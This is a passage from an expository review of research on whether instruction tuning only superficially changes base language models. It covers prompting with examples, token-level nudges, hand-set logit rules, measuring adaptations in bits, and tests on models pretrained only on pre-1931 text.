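| Contents of the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with one another's answers | 5.04 | 5.69 |
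| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Answers alone gave nearly the full benefit, as in response tuning. Questions alone made the models worse, presumably because a list of questions makes another question a likely continuation. Pairing questions with the wrong answers also made them worse, even though the prompt contained the same questions and answers as the correct version. The models seem to have picked up the pattern that answers don't fit their questions. A base model therefore doesn't need to be shown how answers relate to questions, but misleading examples can override what it learned in pretraining.

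Including the questions helped more in a longer prompt. With six examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 on MT-Bench with correct question-answer pairs and 6.98 with answers only. However, this comparison favours the pairs, because the researchers picked the three extra examples by searching for ones that raised the MT-Bench score when correctly paired.

Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with tuning on the same examples, using from 3 to 4,000 of them. With high-quality data, the two methods had almost identical first-turn scores. Tuning was clearly better on the second turn, where prompting scored lower than the base model alone. For single questions, tuning on examples may therefore add little over putting them in the prompt. Tuning helps more when a model has to handle a different kind of exchange from those it has seen.

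### Supplying a few words of the response

Some experiments use even less text than URIAL. In the Chihuahua example, Lin and colleagues report that the base model could write the answer fluently after the opening "Thank you for asking! The". These words contain no information about dogs, but they are the kind of words that come before an answer, and they make another question unlikely to follow. This is only an illustration, and the researchers don't say how often the opening works.

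*Nudging* (2024) uses a more systematic method. A large base model writes the response until its most likely next token has a low probability, which the method treats as a sign of uncertainty. A small tuned model then supplies one word, such as "Sure,", and the base model continues from there. The method relies on two regularities. Base models tend to be uncertain where their predictions differ from those of tuned models, and tuned models of different sizes tend to make similar predictions at these points. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) summarises the result as strong improvements from a few inserted tokens, with the vast majority of the base model's decoding unchanged.

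The small model supplies opening words and also determines when the response ends. At each point of uncertainty, it drafts a short continuation, and if the draft reaches an end token, the method adds the whole draft and finishes the response. So this is good evidence that a base model can write most of an answer, but not that it would stop when the answer is complete.

*Beyond Surface Alignment*, which reports similar experiments with Llama-3-70B, suggests why a word or two can have such a large effect. Both base and tuned models have fewer plausible continuations as their own text gets longer. When the researchers replaced that text with random tokens, the number of plausible continuations rose, then fell again as the model wrote more. Each word a model writes therefore helps commit it to a particular kind of text. Tuning reduces the number of continuations mostly at the start, when a base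 model might still write a list of questions, a forum post or an answer.

### Three rules written by hand

Both prompts and nudges use text from a person or a tuned model that shows what an assistant sounds like. Hewitt and colleagues avoided this by writing three simple rules that adjust the probabilities of a base model's next token. Write *c* for the text so far and *w* for a possible next token. The adapted model combines the base model's distribution with one defined by the rules:

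$$p_a(w \mid c)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid c)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid c)}{Z(c)}$$

Here *Z*(*c*) is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. Each rule gives some tokens a score, and *r*(*w*, *c*) is a token's total. The rules' distribution is proportional to *e* raised to this total, so the formula simplifies to

$$p_a(w \mid c)\propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid c)\,e^{r(w,c)}$$

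A score of 0 therefore leaves a token's weight alone, +1 multiplies it by 2.7, and −5 divides it by about 150.

The first rule raises the score of the end-of-sequence token steadily, by 15 points over 250 tokens. This makes stopping 20 times more likely relative to other tokens after 50 tokens, and about 400 times after 100. The second rule adjusts the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. It penalises "I", "We", "What", "should" and symbols from the markers around each turn, and slightly favours exclamation marks, new lines and the symbols for headings and lists. Hewitt and colleagues penalised words like "I" and "We" because base models used them to begin mistaken refusals. The third rule subtracts 1.5 points from the score of any token already in the response, which cuts the token's weight to 22% of its original value.

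Suppose someone asks for a tiramisu recipe, and the base model can begin its response in only three ways. The base probabilities here are invented, but the scores are real.

| First token | Base probability | Score | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I", as in "I don't know" | 80% | −5 | 0.0067 | 2% |
| "Ingredients" | 15% | 0 | 1 | 51% |
| "#", which opens a heading | 5% | +1 | 2.72 | 47% |

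The base model would probably have declined to answer, whereas the adapted model starts a recipe. None of the rules mentions food or recipes. They only remove a common way of not answering, and the base model's next most likely response is already suitable.

Hewitt and colleagues then removed one rule at a time and measured the win rate of Llama-2-7B against its instruction-tuned version.

| Rules in use | Win rate |
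|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| All three | 24.4% |
| All except the rule for stopping | 10.4% |
| All except the penalty on repeated tokens | 14.3% |
| All except the fixed scores for 15 tokens | 16.3% |

The rule for stopping made the biggest difference, which suggests that the base model tries to answer more often than its very low win rate implies. Some of its losing responses may have been answers that went on too long or repeated themselves. The fixed scores are the most directly connected to answering, and the model still won 16.3% of comparisons without them. The results of Zhao and colleagues fit this interpretation, since their base models did fairly well with a repetition penalty and no examples.

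In the published code, the third rule, which penalizes repeated tokens, appears to apply from the start of the user's turn, so it would also cover the words of the instruction. If so, it directly discouraged the model from repeating the request or writing a similar one, and it may have contributed more to answering than its description suggests.

The rules are simple, but Hewitt and colleagues chose the tokens and scores by hand, using the 56 instructions from their single-task experiments to see what worked. They tested the rules only on Llama-2-7B, and another base model might tend to make different mistakes. The experiment shows that a simple change can be enough to make a base model answer, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning makes the same change.

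The answers were also often poor. The researchers themselves consider only one of their three published samples really good, an explanation of how to play kickball. When they asked how US states got their names, the model described the country's size, population and early settlers, which responds to the question but doesn't answer it. If the adapted model matched its opponent whenever it answered, it could have failed to answer about half of the prompts and still had a win rate of 24.4%.

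### Carrying chat behaviour into another model

If tuning makes much the same simple change to different models, researchers should be able to extract that change from one model and apply it to another. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama 2 in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They first tested how much of tuning's effect they could reproduce by changing only the last step of the base model.

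A language model's layers turn the text so far into a vector, and a final matrix converts this vector into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues left the base model's layers unchanged and trained an addition to the final matrix to match the chat model's output as closely as possible. They call whatever the addition recovers from the chat model "superficial knowledge", because the layers still process the text in the same way and only the choice of words changes.

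| Version of Llama-2-7B | Grade-school maths | Truthful and informative answers | Harmful responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| Base model with new final matrix | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| Chat model | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |

Over the 7B and 13B models together, the new matrix recovered 58% of the improvement in maths and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness. It also eliminated harmful responses. (Tuning the 7B model on LIMA's examples had the opposite effect, raising the rate of harmful responses from 66% to 84%, probably because a model that is readier to answer also answers more harmful requests.)

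The new matrix works only with the model it was trained on, so the researchers needed a different method to transfer the behaviour. They trained a linear map that takes the scores of the base model's *k* most likely next tokens and predicts how tuning would change the scores of all tokens:

$$\ell_{\text{chat}}-\ell_{\text{base}}\approx W\,\operatorname{top}_k(\ell_{\text{base}})$$

Here ℓ stands for a model's list of token scores, and top*ₖ* sets all but the *k* highest to zero. Llama 2 models of different sizes have the same vocabulary, so the map can work with any of them. Chen and colleagues learned it from the 7B models and applied it to the 13B base model without tuning that model. The 13B model's maths accuracy rose from 6.6% to 16.8%, its truthfulness rose from 23% to 55%, and its rate of harmful responses fell from 80% to zero. Maths and truthfulness improved more than when they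 applied the same map to the 7B base model.

This is good evidence that tuning changes both sizes of Llama 2 in partly the same way. The map's only input is the likely next words, so the larger model must have supplied most of the content of its improved answers. But both models come from the same family, and the tests measured correctness and safety rather than whether the models answered. The map was also trained on the same kinds of questions as in the tests, so it is unclear how well it works on other topics.

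A change that is simple in form can still take up a lot of space. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a full matrix from token scores to token scores has about a billion entries. In work that Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss, compressing the whole weight difference between a base model and its tuned version to about one bit per parameter caused little loss of performance. For a model with three billion parameters, that is still three billion bits, a hundred times the size of the largest training set in their own experiments. The weight difference can therefore be far larger than the information that produced it.

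Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, moved layers between base and tuned models. They studied OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and Mistral-7B, and found that the final layers changed most during tuning. Yet swapping a fifth of the layers of OLMo2-13B changed its MMLU score by at most 0.003. MMLU barely tests whether a model answers questions at all, so a similar experiment that counted answers and non-answers would be more informative.

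### Measuring the change in bits

Prompts, rules and weight differences are hard to compare because they change a model in such different ways. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put them on one scale by treating each as a computer program and measuring its length. In their framework, a task *T* consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability for each input and a way of scoring outputs. Task complexity is the length of the shortest program *P* whose average score is at least δ:

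$$C(T_\delta)=\min_{P}\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P)\geq\delta\}$$

Conditional complexity is the same quantity when the program can use a model's weights θ free of charge:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta)=\min_{P}\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\geq\delta\}$$

A program that solves school maths problems without a language model would have to contain rules for English and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. A program that can use a good base model may only need to tell the model what to do. The difference in length is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

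In practice, each program is a short Python script together with whatever data it needs. The standard software libraries don't count towards its length.

| Kind of program | What the script does | What counts besides the script |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Puts the prompt before each question and runs the model | The compressed prompt |
| Training set | Fine-tunes the model on the examples, then runs it | The compressed examples |
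| Adapter | Adds a small set of trained weights, then runs the model | The weights, usually at 16 bits each |

The researchers compress the text using the model itself. A token with probability *q* takes −log₂ *q* bits, which is its training loss converted into bits, so examples that resemble the pretraining text take few bits. Computing time does not count toward a program's length, so a program that fine-tunes a model for hours can still be short.

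On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, the base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Most of the shortest programs in the study were prompts. If the Olmo3-32B program was also a prompt, the script accounts for 3,704 bits and the compressed prompt for 654. The best scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit requirements such as word limits, required programs of slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

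Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that, with Olmo3-7B, the best score on school maths takes about 5 million bits and the best score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit requirements, takes about 25 million, or five times as much. The earlier figures differ by a factor of over 2,000 because they compare a good maths score with the best IFEval score.

Neither figure directly measures the inclination to answer. A model can raise its GSM8K score by answering more often, working through the steps, putting the result where the scoring program can read it, or getting the arithmetic right. IFEval measures compliance with instructions, some of which a model can follow without answering. On either benchmark, a model may begin to answer long before it reaches the score in question, so making it answer may take a smaller change than the figure suggests.

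The framework could measure answering if the scoring function gave full marks to any answer, good or bad. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test this, but earlier experiments suggest the number of bits would be small. "Thank you for asking! The" has 25 characters, or 200 bits before compression. If that opening worked for most questions, the inclination to answer would take at most a few hundred bits beyond the script needed to run the model.

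### Whether gains in reasoning are superficial

Chen and colleagues conclude from their final-matrix experiment that tuning is not entirely superficial. The new matrix left a gap of nine percentage points in maths for the 7B model, and they argue that closing it requires changes in how the model reasons and combines information.

In one of their examples, a customer buys three kinds of pastry for $204, $160 and $330. The base model with the new matrix set out the calculation in the chat model's orderly style and got all three amounts right, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. The chat model wrote the correct total. Even when given the chat model's working, the base model would have rated 8 as more likely than 6 for the first digit of the total. Tuning had therefore changed a token that mattered to the content, but the counts by Lin and colleagues would give it no more weight than a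 "However".

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that changing only the final matrix is a poor way to look for a small adaptation. When they applied the method to Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate compared with other programs. They also see no reason to call something superficial only if a linear change can extract it. Layer experiments by Zhao, Gong and colleagues support their criticism of the method. Training only the top fifth of OLMo2-1B's layers gave 13.5% on GSM8K, compared with 19% for training all of them. With OLMo2-7B, training only the upper-middle fifth gave 37.5%, compared with 28% for all layers. Some of the gap Chen and colleagues found may therefore reflect where they made the change.

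Chen and colleagues call a change superficial if it leaves the model's internal processing alone, whereas Vergara-Browne and colleagues call it superficial if someone can describe it briefly. A short prompt is superficial only in the second sense, because it affects the processing in every layer. Better reasoning could therefore require different internal processing and still take very little information to produce. The reply shows that Chen and colleagues haven't ruled out a small adaptation, but it doesn't show that a change in word choice would be enough.

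Raghavendra and colleagues found that accuracy keeps improving as the tuning set grows. The reply is that reaching a high score may simply require a longer program. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of 151 kilobytes, and much larger programs did not substantially improve the score. But considering one score at a time also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to say how short a program or how high a score would count as superficial. The result of Raghavendra and colleagues still stands as a criticism of the original claim.

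No procedure can find the shortest program for every task, so each measured length is an upper bound. An upper bound can show that a small adaptation exists, and the 4,358-bit result is strong evidence that one does, but it can't show that a large adaptation is necessary, because someone may yet find a much shorter program for IFEval. The measured length also excludes the work of finding the program. A developer might try thousands of prompts and keep the best, but the figure would include only the length of that prompt.

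After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B little further improvement on GSM8K or IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making abilities from pretraining much easier to reach. But both models' post-training had included training data for both tests, which could explain part of the effect. The researchers acknowledge this and ran further experiments on translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The test-specific training data doesn't affect the 4,358-bit result, which comes from a model that had not yet been post-trained.

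## Whether pretraining had already taught answering, and tests on models of old text

If a short prompt or training on a few hundred poems can make a base model answer questions, the model may have learned to answer during pretraining. Developers sometimes deliberately add instructions and responses to pretraining data, and web crawlers collect chatbot conversations that people post online. Pretraining on such text is already a kind of instruction tuning, so a thousand further examples may only bring out behaviour the model has already learned. Experiments on that model would reveal little about what models learn from ordinary text.

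### Instruction data in pretraining

When a pretraining corpus contains an instruction followed by its response, the model learns to predict the response much as it would in instruction tuning, since both stages use the same next-token loss. If such text made up only 0.01% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, it would amount to a billion tokens, more than a thousand times the size of LIMA's training set.

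In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues described instruction tuning during pretraining as "becoming common" and acknowledged that it would make their own results less surprising. *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024) describes doing this deliberately, by adding machine-generated instruction-response pairs to the raw text. The researchers checked whether these pairs contained passages from benchmark questions and found very little new overlap. That check guards against inflated test scores, but it doesn't remove the confound, because a model can learn to answer from pairs unrelated to any test. The FineInstructions collection (2026) has about a billion instructions, which is also enough to serve as pretraining data.

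Outsiders usually can't measure how much of this material a model saw. As An and colleagues note, the developers of the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models used in their main experiments released the weights but not the pretraining data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), which announces a model trained on text from before 1931, points out that modern models are all closely related because they all learned from the web, either directly or through text generated by other models. A recent base model could therefore pick up a chatbot's habits even if its developers never added an instruction set. This makes some recent results harder to interpret than those of 2023. When Qwen3 8B needs only 100 examples to become a good assistant, for instance, the reason could be better selection of those examples or more examples of answering in the pretraining data.

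Ordinary web text also contains many questions with answers. An and colleagues suggest that models may learn how responses relate to instructions from threads on Stack Exchange, a common source of pretraining data. If such threads are enough, ordinary text can teach a model to answer. But if models need instruction data, small tuning sets succeed mainly because developers had already done most of the tuning by including such data in pretraining.

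### Checks on models from 2024

Hewitt and colleagues chose OLMo-7B-Feb2024 as one of their two models because its developers had stated publicly that they did not intentionally include instruction data in its pretraining. The other model, Llama-2-7B, came with no such assurance. OLMo is the weaker model, yet response tuning worked about equally well on both. If hidden instruction data were the main reason that response tuning works, response tuning should probably have worked better on Llama. But chatbot conversations and copies of instruction datasets could still have entered OLMo's pretraining data unintentionally from the web.

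An and colleagues considered the narrower possibility that the pretraining data contained text in the same chat format as their experiments, with the same markers. They think this unlikely because their four base models rarely gave an acceptable response. Human raters rejected 94% to 99% of the base models' responses, compared with 2% to 18% after response tuning.

This argument is reasonable for that one format. A base model that had seen thousands of instructions in a different layout might still fail with unfamiliar markers, and Lin and colleagues found that base models did respond when the prompt had simple labels for the question and the answer. Under their guidelines, the raters also had to reject responses with repeated statements or unrelated content. They would have rejected a response that answered the question and then rambled, so the rejection rates probably overstate how often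 the models didn't answer.

An and colleagues also tested OLMo-7B. After training on responses alone, it won 37% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned counterpart. By the same rough calculation as for Hewitt and colleagues' models, it left at most about a quarter of the prompts unanswered. When the training responses included refusals, it refused 68% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 97% for the instruction-tuned version. So two teams got OLMo-7B to answer a broad range of prompts, although its developers had not deliberately given it instruction data. This is the best evidence from models trained on the modern web that such data aren't necessary.

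An and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on text that doesn't answer anything. They had GPT-4o rewrite 1,000 news passages in a friendly, conversational tone, then trained the model on them as if they were an assistant's responses. When asked how bees make honey, the model gave a short, sensible explanation. GPT-4 rated the model's helpfulness at 3.20 out of 5 across a range of instructions. The news passages could hardly have taught it to answer questions, so most of that habit must have come from pretraining. However, nobody outside Meta knows how much instruction data Llama-3.1 saw, so the result doesn't show what kind of text the habit came from.

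The habit also seems stronger in models with more pretraining. Across three training sets, raters accepted an average of 84% of the responses from a response-tuned Gemma-2-2B, pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, and 90% of those from Gemma-2-9B, pretrained on 8 trillion. The larger model may have benefited from its size, from more ordinary text or from more instruction data, and this comparison can't separate the three.

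### Models that stop before chatbots

Another approach is to pretrain a model on text from before chatbots existed. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) did this for research on financial forecasting, where results are misleading if the model's training data covers the period being forecast. The researchers built a series of small models, ChronoGPT-Instruct, with cutoff years from 1999 to 2024, using only documents with a known publication date. They tuned the models on more than 425,000 pairs of instructions and responses. GPT-4.1 screened the pairs, and the researchers kept only those it classified, with the highest confidence, as needing no knowledge from after 1999.

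The 1999 model won 12.6% of comparisons with Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a tuned model of similar size that had seen about 31 times as much pretraining text. The win rate was 13.2% for the 2005 model, 16.2% for the 2010 model and 16.8% for the 2024 model. Most of the increase therefore came by 2010, more than a decade before anyone could post a conversation with ChatGPT. If transcripts of that kind were what made tuning work, the 2024 model should have been well ahead of the 2010 one. (It may not have seen many, since its sources included archived news and scientific literature as well as web pages.)

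The series is less useful for judging how much the models had learned before tuning, because 425,000 pairs are enough to teach a model to answer even if pretraining had taught it nothing about answering. A better test would combine old pretraining text with a tuning set as small as LIMA's.

### TypewriterLM and its two tuning sets

A historical language model, which is pretrained only on text written before a chosen date, makes this combination possible. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on English text from 1700 to 1913. The corpus has about 54 billion tokens, nearly 98% of them from digitised books in Harvard Library's collections. It contains no instruction data, chatbot transcripts or web forums, except for anything the researchers' filters missed.

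Tuning such a model is difficult, because responses from a modern writer or a modern language model would bring in modern knowledge and habits. Luo and colleagues therefore built every response from a passage in an old document. Write *p* for the passage, *V*(*p*) for the set of words in it, and *A* for a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Every word *w* of the response then had to satisfy

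$$w \in V(p)\cup A$$

A program discarded any response that broke this rule, with some allowance for word endings and scanning errors. A response built from a passage about tea, for example, could not mention caffeine unless the passage did.

The smaller tuning set, History-LIMA, follows LIMA's method and has 1,000 single exchanges. A language model ranked the candidate responses, Claude Opus wrote an instruction to fit each one, and human reviewers looked for modern knowledge. The researchers then added 30 dialogues, half from works such as catechisms and the writings of Dickens, and half from British parliamentary debates. For the larger set, History-SelfInstruct, they trained TypewriterLM to write an instruction for a given response and used it on a large collection of responses from old texts. A language model filtered the results, leaving 287,860 pairs. Training made 15 passes over the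 small set and one over the large set.

Modern models therefore helped to make both sets. The vocabulary rule also doesn't control how words are arranged, so a response could use only Victorian vocabulary and still get to the point as a modern assistant's would. But far more of the sets' content comes from old text than is the case for an ordinary tuning set.

In the published samples, the researchers asked the model tuned on the small set for the meanings of nine words, and it answered with a definition each time. It described a coach as "a covered vehicle for the conveyance of passengers", and it took "matches" to mean the act of matching things rather than sticks for lighting a fire.

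For a broader test, Luo and colleagues selected 376 AlpacaEval prompts that a model trained on old text could plausibly answer. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare TypewriterLM's responses with those of GPT-1900, a smaller model trained on pre-1900 text whose tuning data came from modern language models with no restriction on vocabulary. They also selected 263 suitable prompts from IFEval and compared the models on four versions of its score.

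| Tuning set | Pairs | Win rate against GPT-1900 | IFEval, compared with GPT-1900 | IFEval, compared with talkie-1930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-LIMA | 1,030 | 46.5% | No significant difference | Significantly worse on all four scores |
| History-SelfInstruct | 287,860 | 42.0% | No significant difference | Significant difference on one score |

With 376 prompts, chance could move a win rate by about five points in either direction. The small set's result is therefore compatible with equal quality, and the two sets' results are too close to show that 1,000 pairs are better than 287,860. Still, the extra pairs clearly brought no large gain in judged quality. They may have improved compliance, since the version tuned on them came closer to talkie-1930 on IFEval. This would fit the earlier finding that models need few examples to learn to answer but more to learn to meet detailed requirements.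 However, Luo and colleagues compared each version with other models rather than comparing the two directly, so the evidence for this is indirect.

Neither benchmark shows how often TypewriterLM answered. A win rate near 50% means only that it did about as well as GPT-1900, which has less than half as many parameters and may have failed on many prompts. The IFEval scores are also very low. Under strict checking, GPT-1900 met 15.4% of the individual requirements and talkie-1930 met 22.6%. Both scores are lower than the one Vergara-Browne and colleagues got from an adapted model with random weights, though the prompts and scoring may not be strictly comparable.

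Modern wording also puts historical models at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite a common-sense test in 19th-century prose, the accuracy of the untuned TypewriterLM rose from about 36% to 40%, while that of GPT-2 XL, which was trained on web text, fell from 48% to 41%. A historical model may therefore fail to answer a question in modern English that it would answer in older English.

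### Recall before and after tuning

A test of historical knowledge is more informative, because Luo and colleagues gave it to TypewriterLM before and after tuning. They collected events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and kept the 1,744 that a modern model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, could date and explain. Of these, 576 took place before TypewriterLM's cutoff and 1,168 after it. Each question described an event, asked whether the model knew of it, and asked for an explanation and the year. Gemini graded the answers by two criteria. The relaxed one required at least one correct detail that was not in the question, such as the outcome or a participant. The strict one also required the correct year.

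In a separate measurement, the researchers checked how well each model predicted the text of the event descriptions and their years. They expressed the result in bits per byte,

$$\text{BPB}=\frac{\text{NLL}}{B\ln 2}$$

where NLL is the model's total loss on the text, in natural logarithms, and *B* is the length of the text in bytes. A lower figure means better prediction.

| Version of TypewriterLM | Earlier events, relaxed | Earlier events, strict | Later events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Bits per byte, earlier events |
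|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 6.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.24 |
| Tuned on History-LIMA | 20.5% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.96 |
| Tuned on History-SelfInstruct | 20.3% | 6.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 1.23 |

After tuning on the small set, TypewriterLM's relaxed score rose from about 35 of the earlier events to about 118. The tuning data are unlikely to have taught it the additional 83. That would have required about one in twelve of the thousand examples to cover an event from the test, and the model to remember every one. The large set had room for far more facts, but tuning on it produced no more relaxed recall than tuning on the small one. More likely, the model had learned the information in pretraining but seldom gave it in reply to a question until tuning made it more ready to answer.

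Events after 1913 act as a control. If tuning had simply made the model's text more plausible, and a lenient judge had given it credit for vague statements, the model's apparent knowledge of these events should also have risen. It stayed below 1%, at about five events before tuning and three or four after tuning on the small set.

The figures for bits per byte support the same interpretation. Tuning on the large set hardly changed how well the model predicted descriptions of earlier events, and tuning on the small set made its predictions much worse, yet relaxed recall more than tripled in both cases. Better recall therefore didn't depend on the model becoming better at predicting text about history. (The measure also reflects wording, and 15 passes over a small set can make a model worse at predicting any text unlike its training responses, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the model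 forgot the events.)

The control isn't perfect, because it is easier to guess about a familiar world. A model trained on nineteenth-century books could read about a treaty between two empires and sometimes guess correctly which province they were fighting over, but it would have no basis for a similar guess about the World Wide Web. Some of the gain on the relaxed criterion could therefore come from better guessing. Guessing the correct year is much harder, and on the strict criterion the small set still clearly raised the score, from about 5 events to 21, though this involves far fewer events.

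Testing on the later events also can't show whether the model learned old facts during tuning. The responses in both sets come from old documents, some of which may describe events in the test. This could help explain why the large set led to a higher strict score than the small one, although the large set also gave the model more practice at stating dates.

The test scores a wrong answer the same as no answer, which is its most important gap as evidence about the disposition to answer. An untuned model that replies with another question gets the same zero as a tuned model that names the wrong king. The rise in recall could therefore reflect more frequent answers, better answers, or both. Counting the replies that attempted an answer would show how much each contributed.

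Some text from after 1913 got into the corpus. TypewriterLM answered correctly that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and Luo and colleagues identified a likely source in a series of reports on American mineral resources. The series began in 1882, and the library record gave that year even for later volumes. An earlier version of the model had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789. These leaks matter much more for tests of the model's knowledge than for whether its training data included examples of an AI assistant answering questions, since twentieth-century government reports contain no chatbot transcripts.

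### talkie-1930 and its modern judges

The talkie project trained a larger historical model but relied more heavily on modern models to tune it. Levine and colleagues pretrained talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They then tuned it in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on pairs of instructions and responses from old books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias.
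2. They generated prompts for tasks such as summarising a document or answering a direct question, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's responses. Training then made the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones, a method called direct preference optimisation.
3. They fine-tuned it again on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

During the second stage, the judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The starting rating suggests that pairs from old books had not made talkie good at following instructions, but it doesn't show whether talkie was failing to answer or answering badly.

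Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from an AI judge inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After this kind of training, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version wrote in "listicles", the numbered lists typical of web articles. Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use their own historical models as judges. In *Introducing talkie*, a blog post about the release, Willison (2026) writes that Mr. Chatterbox, a similar model trained on Victorian text, also needed synthetic conversations from modern models.

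Willison also asked talkie to generate an SVG (a type of image file) of a pelican riding a bicycle, a request no one could have made in 1930. It replied that such an SVG "was generated in 1860" and described how the pelican sat on the saddle. The reply is nonsense, but talkie clearly treated an unfamiliar request as something to answer. But talkie had received so much feedback from Claude that this can't show that old text and a few examples would have been enough to teach it to do so.

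The same problem affects talkie's results on the recall test. According to Luo and colleagues, tuning raised its recall of events before its cutoff from 8.8% to 53.3% on the relaxed criterion and from 2.9% to 34.5% on the strict one. Its apparent recall of later events again stayed below 1%. Guessing can't explain most of the gain, because talkie gave the correct year for about 250 events. But its tuning data included encyclopedia entries, and Claude, its partner in the training conversations, had extensive knowledge of the nineteenth century. The results for later events suggest that few modern facts reached talkie through Claude, but they can't show whether older facts did. TypewriterLM's smaller gain is therefore better evidence that tuning improves access to what a model learned in pretraining.

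Luo and colleagues also describe Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. They cite it among earlier projects that focused on filtering pretraining text by date, whereas they also restrict the vocabulary of their tuning data. A chat version of Ranke-4B would be a useful second test of answering only if its tuning data also excluded modern responses.

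### Questions and answers in old books

A model pretrained without the modern web still gets practice at answering, because old books also contain questions and answers. Catechisms, for example, teach religious doctrine through questions with set replies, a format close enough to chat that Luo and colleagues took some of their tuning dialogues from them. TypewriterLM's pretraining corpus also has 193 million tokens of parliamentary debates and 39 million tokens of proceedings from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where lawyers question witnesses. The court proceedings are only 0.07% of the corpus, but they are about 50 times the size of LIMA's training set.

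Tests on historical models therefore can't show that a model learns to answer without ever having seen answers, but they can show whether it needs instruction data or chatbot transcripts in pretraining. The results for TypewriterLM suggest that it doesn't. Its pretraining text almost certainly contained neither, and a thousand examples were enough for it to answer questions and recall more of what it knew.

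A few examples might also teach a habit that the model did not learn in pretraining. Levine and colleagues gave historical models several example Python programs in the prompt, then asked them to write new ones. The models solved a small share of the problems, given 100 attempts at each, although Python did not exist until decades after 1930. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. But treating the user's text as a request may also be a fairly simple pattern, so a model that starts doing so after a few examples didn't necessarily have the habit already.

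Researchers could test this with existing models. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers a "modern twin" of talkie's base model with the same architecture and amount of training computation. Levine and colleagues trained the twin on web text. Someone could tune both models on the same few hundred pairs from old books, without an AI judge, and count how many questions each answers. If the twin needed far fewer examples, the likely reason would be something in the modern web text.

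Scanning errors make old text much harder to learn from, which complicates these tests. Levine and colleagues found that training on conventional machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. A historical model might therefore answer badly because of scanning errors rather than because its pretraining text contained too few answers. Pretraining two historical models on equally clean text, one with the catechisms, trials and other dialogues and one without them, would avoid this problem. It would also test whether pretraining text has to include answers before a small tuning set can make a model answer questions.

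## Whether tuning adds facts, and how models treat questions they cannot answer

TypewriterLM's better recall after tuning could partly reflect facts in its tuning data. To rule this out, researchers need to know which of those facts the model had already learned. Experiments that control for this suggest that tuning on new facts rarely helps a model and can make it worse at recalling old ones. Other experiments test the disposition account's prediction that a model trained always to answer should do so even when it hasn't learned the answer or the question has none.

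### Sorting facts into known and unknown

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used short factual questions from the database Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. Before tuning PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, they tested what it already knew. They put each question after four worked examples and recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They did this with ten different sets of examples, which gave 170 answers per question.

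| Category | Most likely answer | Answers drawn at random | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always correct | Not considered | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Sometimes correct | Not considered | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
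| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

They then made tuning sets of a fixed size, about six times as large as LIMA's, and varied the share of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so memorising the tuning answers could not help.

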